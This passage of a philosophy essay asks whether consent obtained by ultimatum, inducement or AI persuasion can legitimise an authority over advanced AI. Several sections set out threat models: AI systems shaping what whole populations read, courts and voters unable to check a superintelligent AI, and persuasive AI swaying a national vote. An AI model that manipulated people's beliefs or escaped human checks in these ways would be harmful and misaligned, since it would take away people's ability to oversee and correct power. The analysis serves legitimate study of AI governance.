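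Others doubt that void refusals can support political authority. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that consent theories, including this one, share too few of the virtues of everyday consent to establish a duty to obey the state. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, rejects a wider family of theories, which hold that a state can have authority just because it is best placed to do something important. He describes a leader who seizes control in an emergency. The others should follow her orders because she is telling them to do the right things. But they could have that duty even if she had no authority, and it would end when her orders stopped being right. Similarly, if a government forces others to accept safety rules, it may have no authority over them, and their duty to comply may last only as long as the rules are right.

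### Acceptance that power has produced

People under such an authority might come to accept it years later. Bernard Williams thought that a state must offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power, because otherwise its rule is only successful domination. Rulers can produce acceptance by indoctrination, so under his critical theory principle, accepting a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" being justified.

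Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads this as an objection to a kind of circular reasoning. People believe their rulers are trustworthy because the rulers taught them to, and they have no independent way to check. Rossi compares this to a scholar reviewing his own paper for a journal. His report might be accurate, but no sensible editor would rely on it.

However, every society shapes its members' beliefs. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, Newey (2019) points out that schools may force pupils to learn Boyle's law on the pressure and volume of gases, but this does not make it wrong to believe the law. He also doubts that anyone can say what people would have believed without indoctrination, since they would have rejected the regime in some imaginable versions of their lives and accepted it in others. He thinks observers tend to answer this question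 according to their own politics.

Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene argue that support for a ruler can help legitimise his rule even if his own power produced that support. Rossi replies that people with a distorted picture of their society cannot tell whether they live in a political order or in a war that one side has stopped fighting. He accepts that societies must pass on beliefs, but would be most suspicious of beliefs that support a very unequal distribution of power and come from the people who benefit from it. He admits that this counts against many familiar hierarchies, including states and families.

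To judge a taught belief, it seems more useful to ask whether people could discover that it was false than what they would have believed without schooling. A pupil can check Boyle's law with a syringe and a pressure gauge, and physicists in rival countries get the same result. A lesson that the world authority had prevented five catastrophes would be much harder to check if only the authority's staff could see the evidence. Acceptance of the authority based on that lesson would deserve little weight, even if the lesson were true.

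Aytac thinks that Williams's principle is too broad for a theory of state power. In his example, a ruler discriminates against one group, and the rest of the population accepts his rule only because this gives them a strong sense of shared identity with him. The ruler's power produced their acceptance, but he did not coerce them. Aytac would discount acceptance only if the power in question produced it and the ruler exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it. He would still discount acceptance produced by compulsory indoctrination and censorship.

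This matters when one country controls a technology, because pride might lead its citizens to approve of its dominance over the rest of the world. On Aytac's version, their approval would not fail the test, and perhaps it should count in their own case. But it would give their government no authority over foreigners, who would be in the same position as the group that the ruler mistreats.

### A standard for global institutions

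In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a less demanding standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They did not consider the consent of states sufficient, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often have no practical choice but to agree.

Under their standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must respect the most basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and roughly follow its own declared aims and procedures. It must also give outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions, and allow them to challenge and revise its terms.

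Most of these conditions concern how an institution behaves now, so an institution that began with a threat could meet them later. An authority that prevented a catastrophe and otherwise left people alone might do well on human rights and benefits. Continuing consent would be harder to achieve, since it means little unless democratic states could withdraw it. Openness would also be harder, because publishing the details of a dangerous technology might help others build it. Inspectors chosen by other governments could see the secrets without publishing them, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors.

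The standard may also be too lenient for this purpose. Members of a trade body that becomes unjust can leave or ignore it, though doing so has drawbacks. If nobody could disobey a world authority, a mistaken judgement that it was legitimate could be much harder to correct, so that judgement should require much stronger evidence.

### Why later acceptance may prove little

Hume's usurper seemed to have his subjects' consent until they cheered the return of their old king. A ruler with a powerful enough technology could prevent such a return, and outsiders might never learn what his subjects really thought of him.

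Whoever controlled an advanced AI system might also use it to write much of what people read, or decide which questions their AI assistants would answer. People who could not leave or organise would have reason to make the best of their situation and might sincerely come to like it. If automated systems enforced the rules, the arrangement could outlast everyone who remembered the alternatives.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can follow a minister's reasons, notice when he abuses his power and judge whether he has done well. Rost finds that this assumption would fail for a superintelligent AI with limited governing powers. Courts, auditors and voters normally act as separate checks, but all would weaken together if none could understand what the AI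 was doing.

People who controlled such a system could cause a similar problem if everyone else had much weaker ones. Apparently independent bodies might approve of these people's conduct after relying on the same explanations, so five approvals would be little better evidence than one.

### People who never signed

On Simmons's view, a state can be legitimate for some of the people under it and not for others, because legitimacy is judged separately for each person. A treaty that a hundred governments signed freely would therefore not automatically bind their citizens, and it would be even harder to explain how it bound the citizens of countries that refused to sign. Many governments did not gain power by consent, so they have no consent from their citizens to pass on.

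About 130 million people are born each year, so after thirty years nearly four billion people would have been born under an arrangement that nobody had asked them about. Estlund's answer is that this makes no difference if refusing would have been wrong and the refusal would have been void. That might cover a ban on making a virus that could kill everyone, because refusing such a ban would probably be wrong in any generation. But it can hardly cover the rest of a government's powers, since nobody today knows what dangers people will face in a century or who will be best placed to deal with them.

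Future people also have a strong interest in avoiding catastrophe, and they would not have agreed to uncontrolled spread of the technology either. Whatever the present generation does, it will impose risks on them without their consent. This is a reason to prevent disasters that they could not undo, but also a reason against a permanent ruler, since they could not undo that choice either.

### Three offers

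Suppose a country with a decisive lead in advanced AI wants a smaller country to accept its control over all AI research and use. It could issue an ultimatum, offer generous benefits, or use persuasive AI systems to talk to the smaller country's voters.

| Test | Ultimatum | Generous benefits | Persuasive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could voters refuse safely? | No | Only if the leader would respect a refusal | Yes, if it makes no threat |
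| Could they see what was influencing them? | Yes | Mostly | Perhaps not |
| Would agreement show that they accept the terms? | Hardly | To some extent | Only if others could answer the arguments |

The ultimatum gives the smaller country thirty days to sign before the leader destroys its computing centres. If the country was about to release something catastrophic, the leader might be entitled to stop it, with or without a signature. If the country was doing nothing dangerous, the threat wrongs it. The ultimatum does have the advantage of being open. Everyone knows why the country signed, so its people can reject the agreement once they are safe, and foreign governments have no excuse for treating its consent as voluntary.

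In the second offer, the leader promises cheap energy and new medicines in return for control, without mentioning that it could disable the smaller country's army in an afternoon. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose view Rost applies to AI, people are unfree whenever someone can interfere with them unchecked, even if that person never does. On that view, no agreement with such a powerful leader could be completely free.

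Some such agreements would still be much freer than others. If several countries had already refused and the leader had left them alone, voters would have good evidence that they could refuse too. The leader could deliver some of the benefits before the vote and promise not to take them back if voters refused. It may owe people some of those benefits anyway. If a medicine costs almost nothing to copy and people are dying without it, they arguably have a claim to it. Withholding it until they sign would then be a threat on the moral baseline, which compares a proposal with what people are already owed.

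In the third offer, an AI system talks to every voter for an hour, and 90 percent then vote yes in a secret and honest ballot. Suppose the system made no threats and told no lies. If it could also have persuaded 90 percent to accept a terrible arrangement, the result is no evidence that this one is good. But people are entitled to make unwise choices, so the vote might still bind them. It should not bind them if the system left out the best arguments for refusing, because their consent would then be poorly informed.

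A second vote could help to settle the matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with debaters and other human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded by the follow-up survey. The smaller country could wait a year before voting again and give the agreement's opponents equally capable AI systems. If a large majority still voted yes, and could safely have voted no, it would be hard to name an actual transfer of power with better consent. If the leader refused to allow the second vote, voters would have reason to suspect that it did not expect to win.

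### What could make such consent more reliable

Independent advice would help against persuasion, and perhaps against a misleading offer. When a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, for example, English courts require the bank to take reasonable steps to make sure that a solicitor has explained the risks to her. For an agreement about advanced AI, the advisers would need AI systems that the other side had not built and could not influence. Otherwise, they might just repeat the other side's arguments. Advice does little against an ultimatum, because the victims already understand their position and are still afraid.

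Time limits work best when the authority ends automatically unless people renew it, because people who are tired or divided then do not have to organise to end it. The Enabling Act had such a limit, but a Reichstag of Nazis and their guests renewed it. So the people who decide on renewal must not owe their seats to the authority, and the authority must not be able to continue without their approval. For instance, other countries could control replacement parts or some of the keys needed to run the system.

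The right to renegotiate depends on the same kind of leverage, as it would for an interim coalition in charge of AGI. One way to preserve leverage is to transfer power in stages. The authority might begin with inspections and receive further powers only after outside reviewers had confirmed that it used its existing ones properly. This is slower than a single agreement, and a government that sincerely believes disaster is months away will object to the delay. The authority could still start with the narrow powers needed to prevent that disaster.

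Rost expects better institutional design to help limit an AI's mandate and make institutions resilient. He is less hopeful about giving people understandable reasons for the AI's decisions or protecting them from domination, which he thinks require new political theory. If he is right, careful drafting could make a very unequal agreement safer without making it fully legitimate.

The right to leave is the hardest remedy to provide. If a country could leave and immediately build the dangerous technology, the authority could not do its job. But a country could leave the authority's political and economic arrangements while remaining subject to the ban and to inspections, which might be enforceable without its consent. It would regain control of its taxes, courts and other research. An authority that wanted only to prevent a catastrophe would lose little by allowing this.
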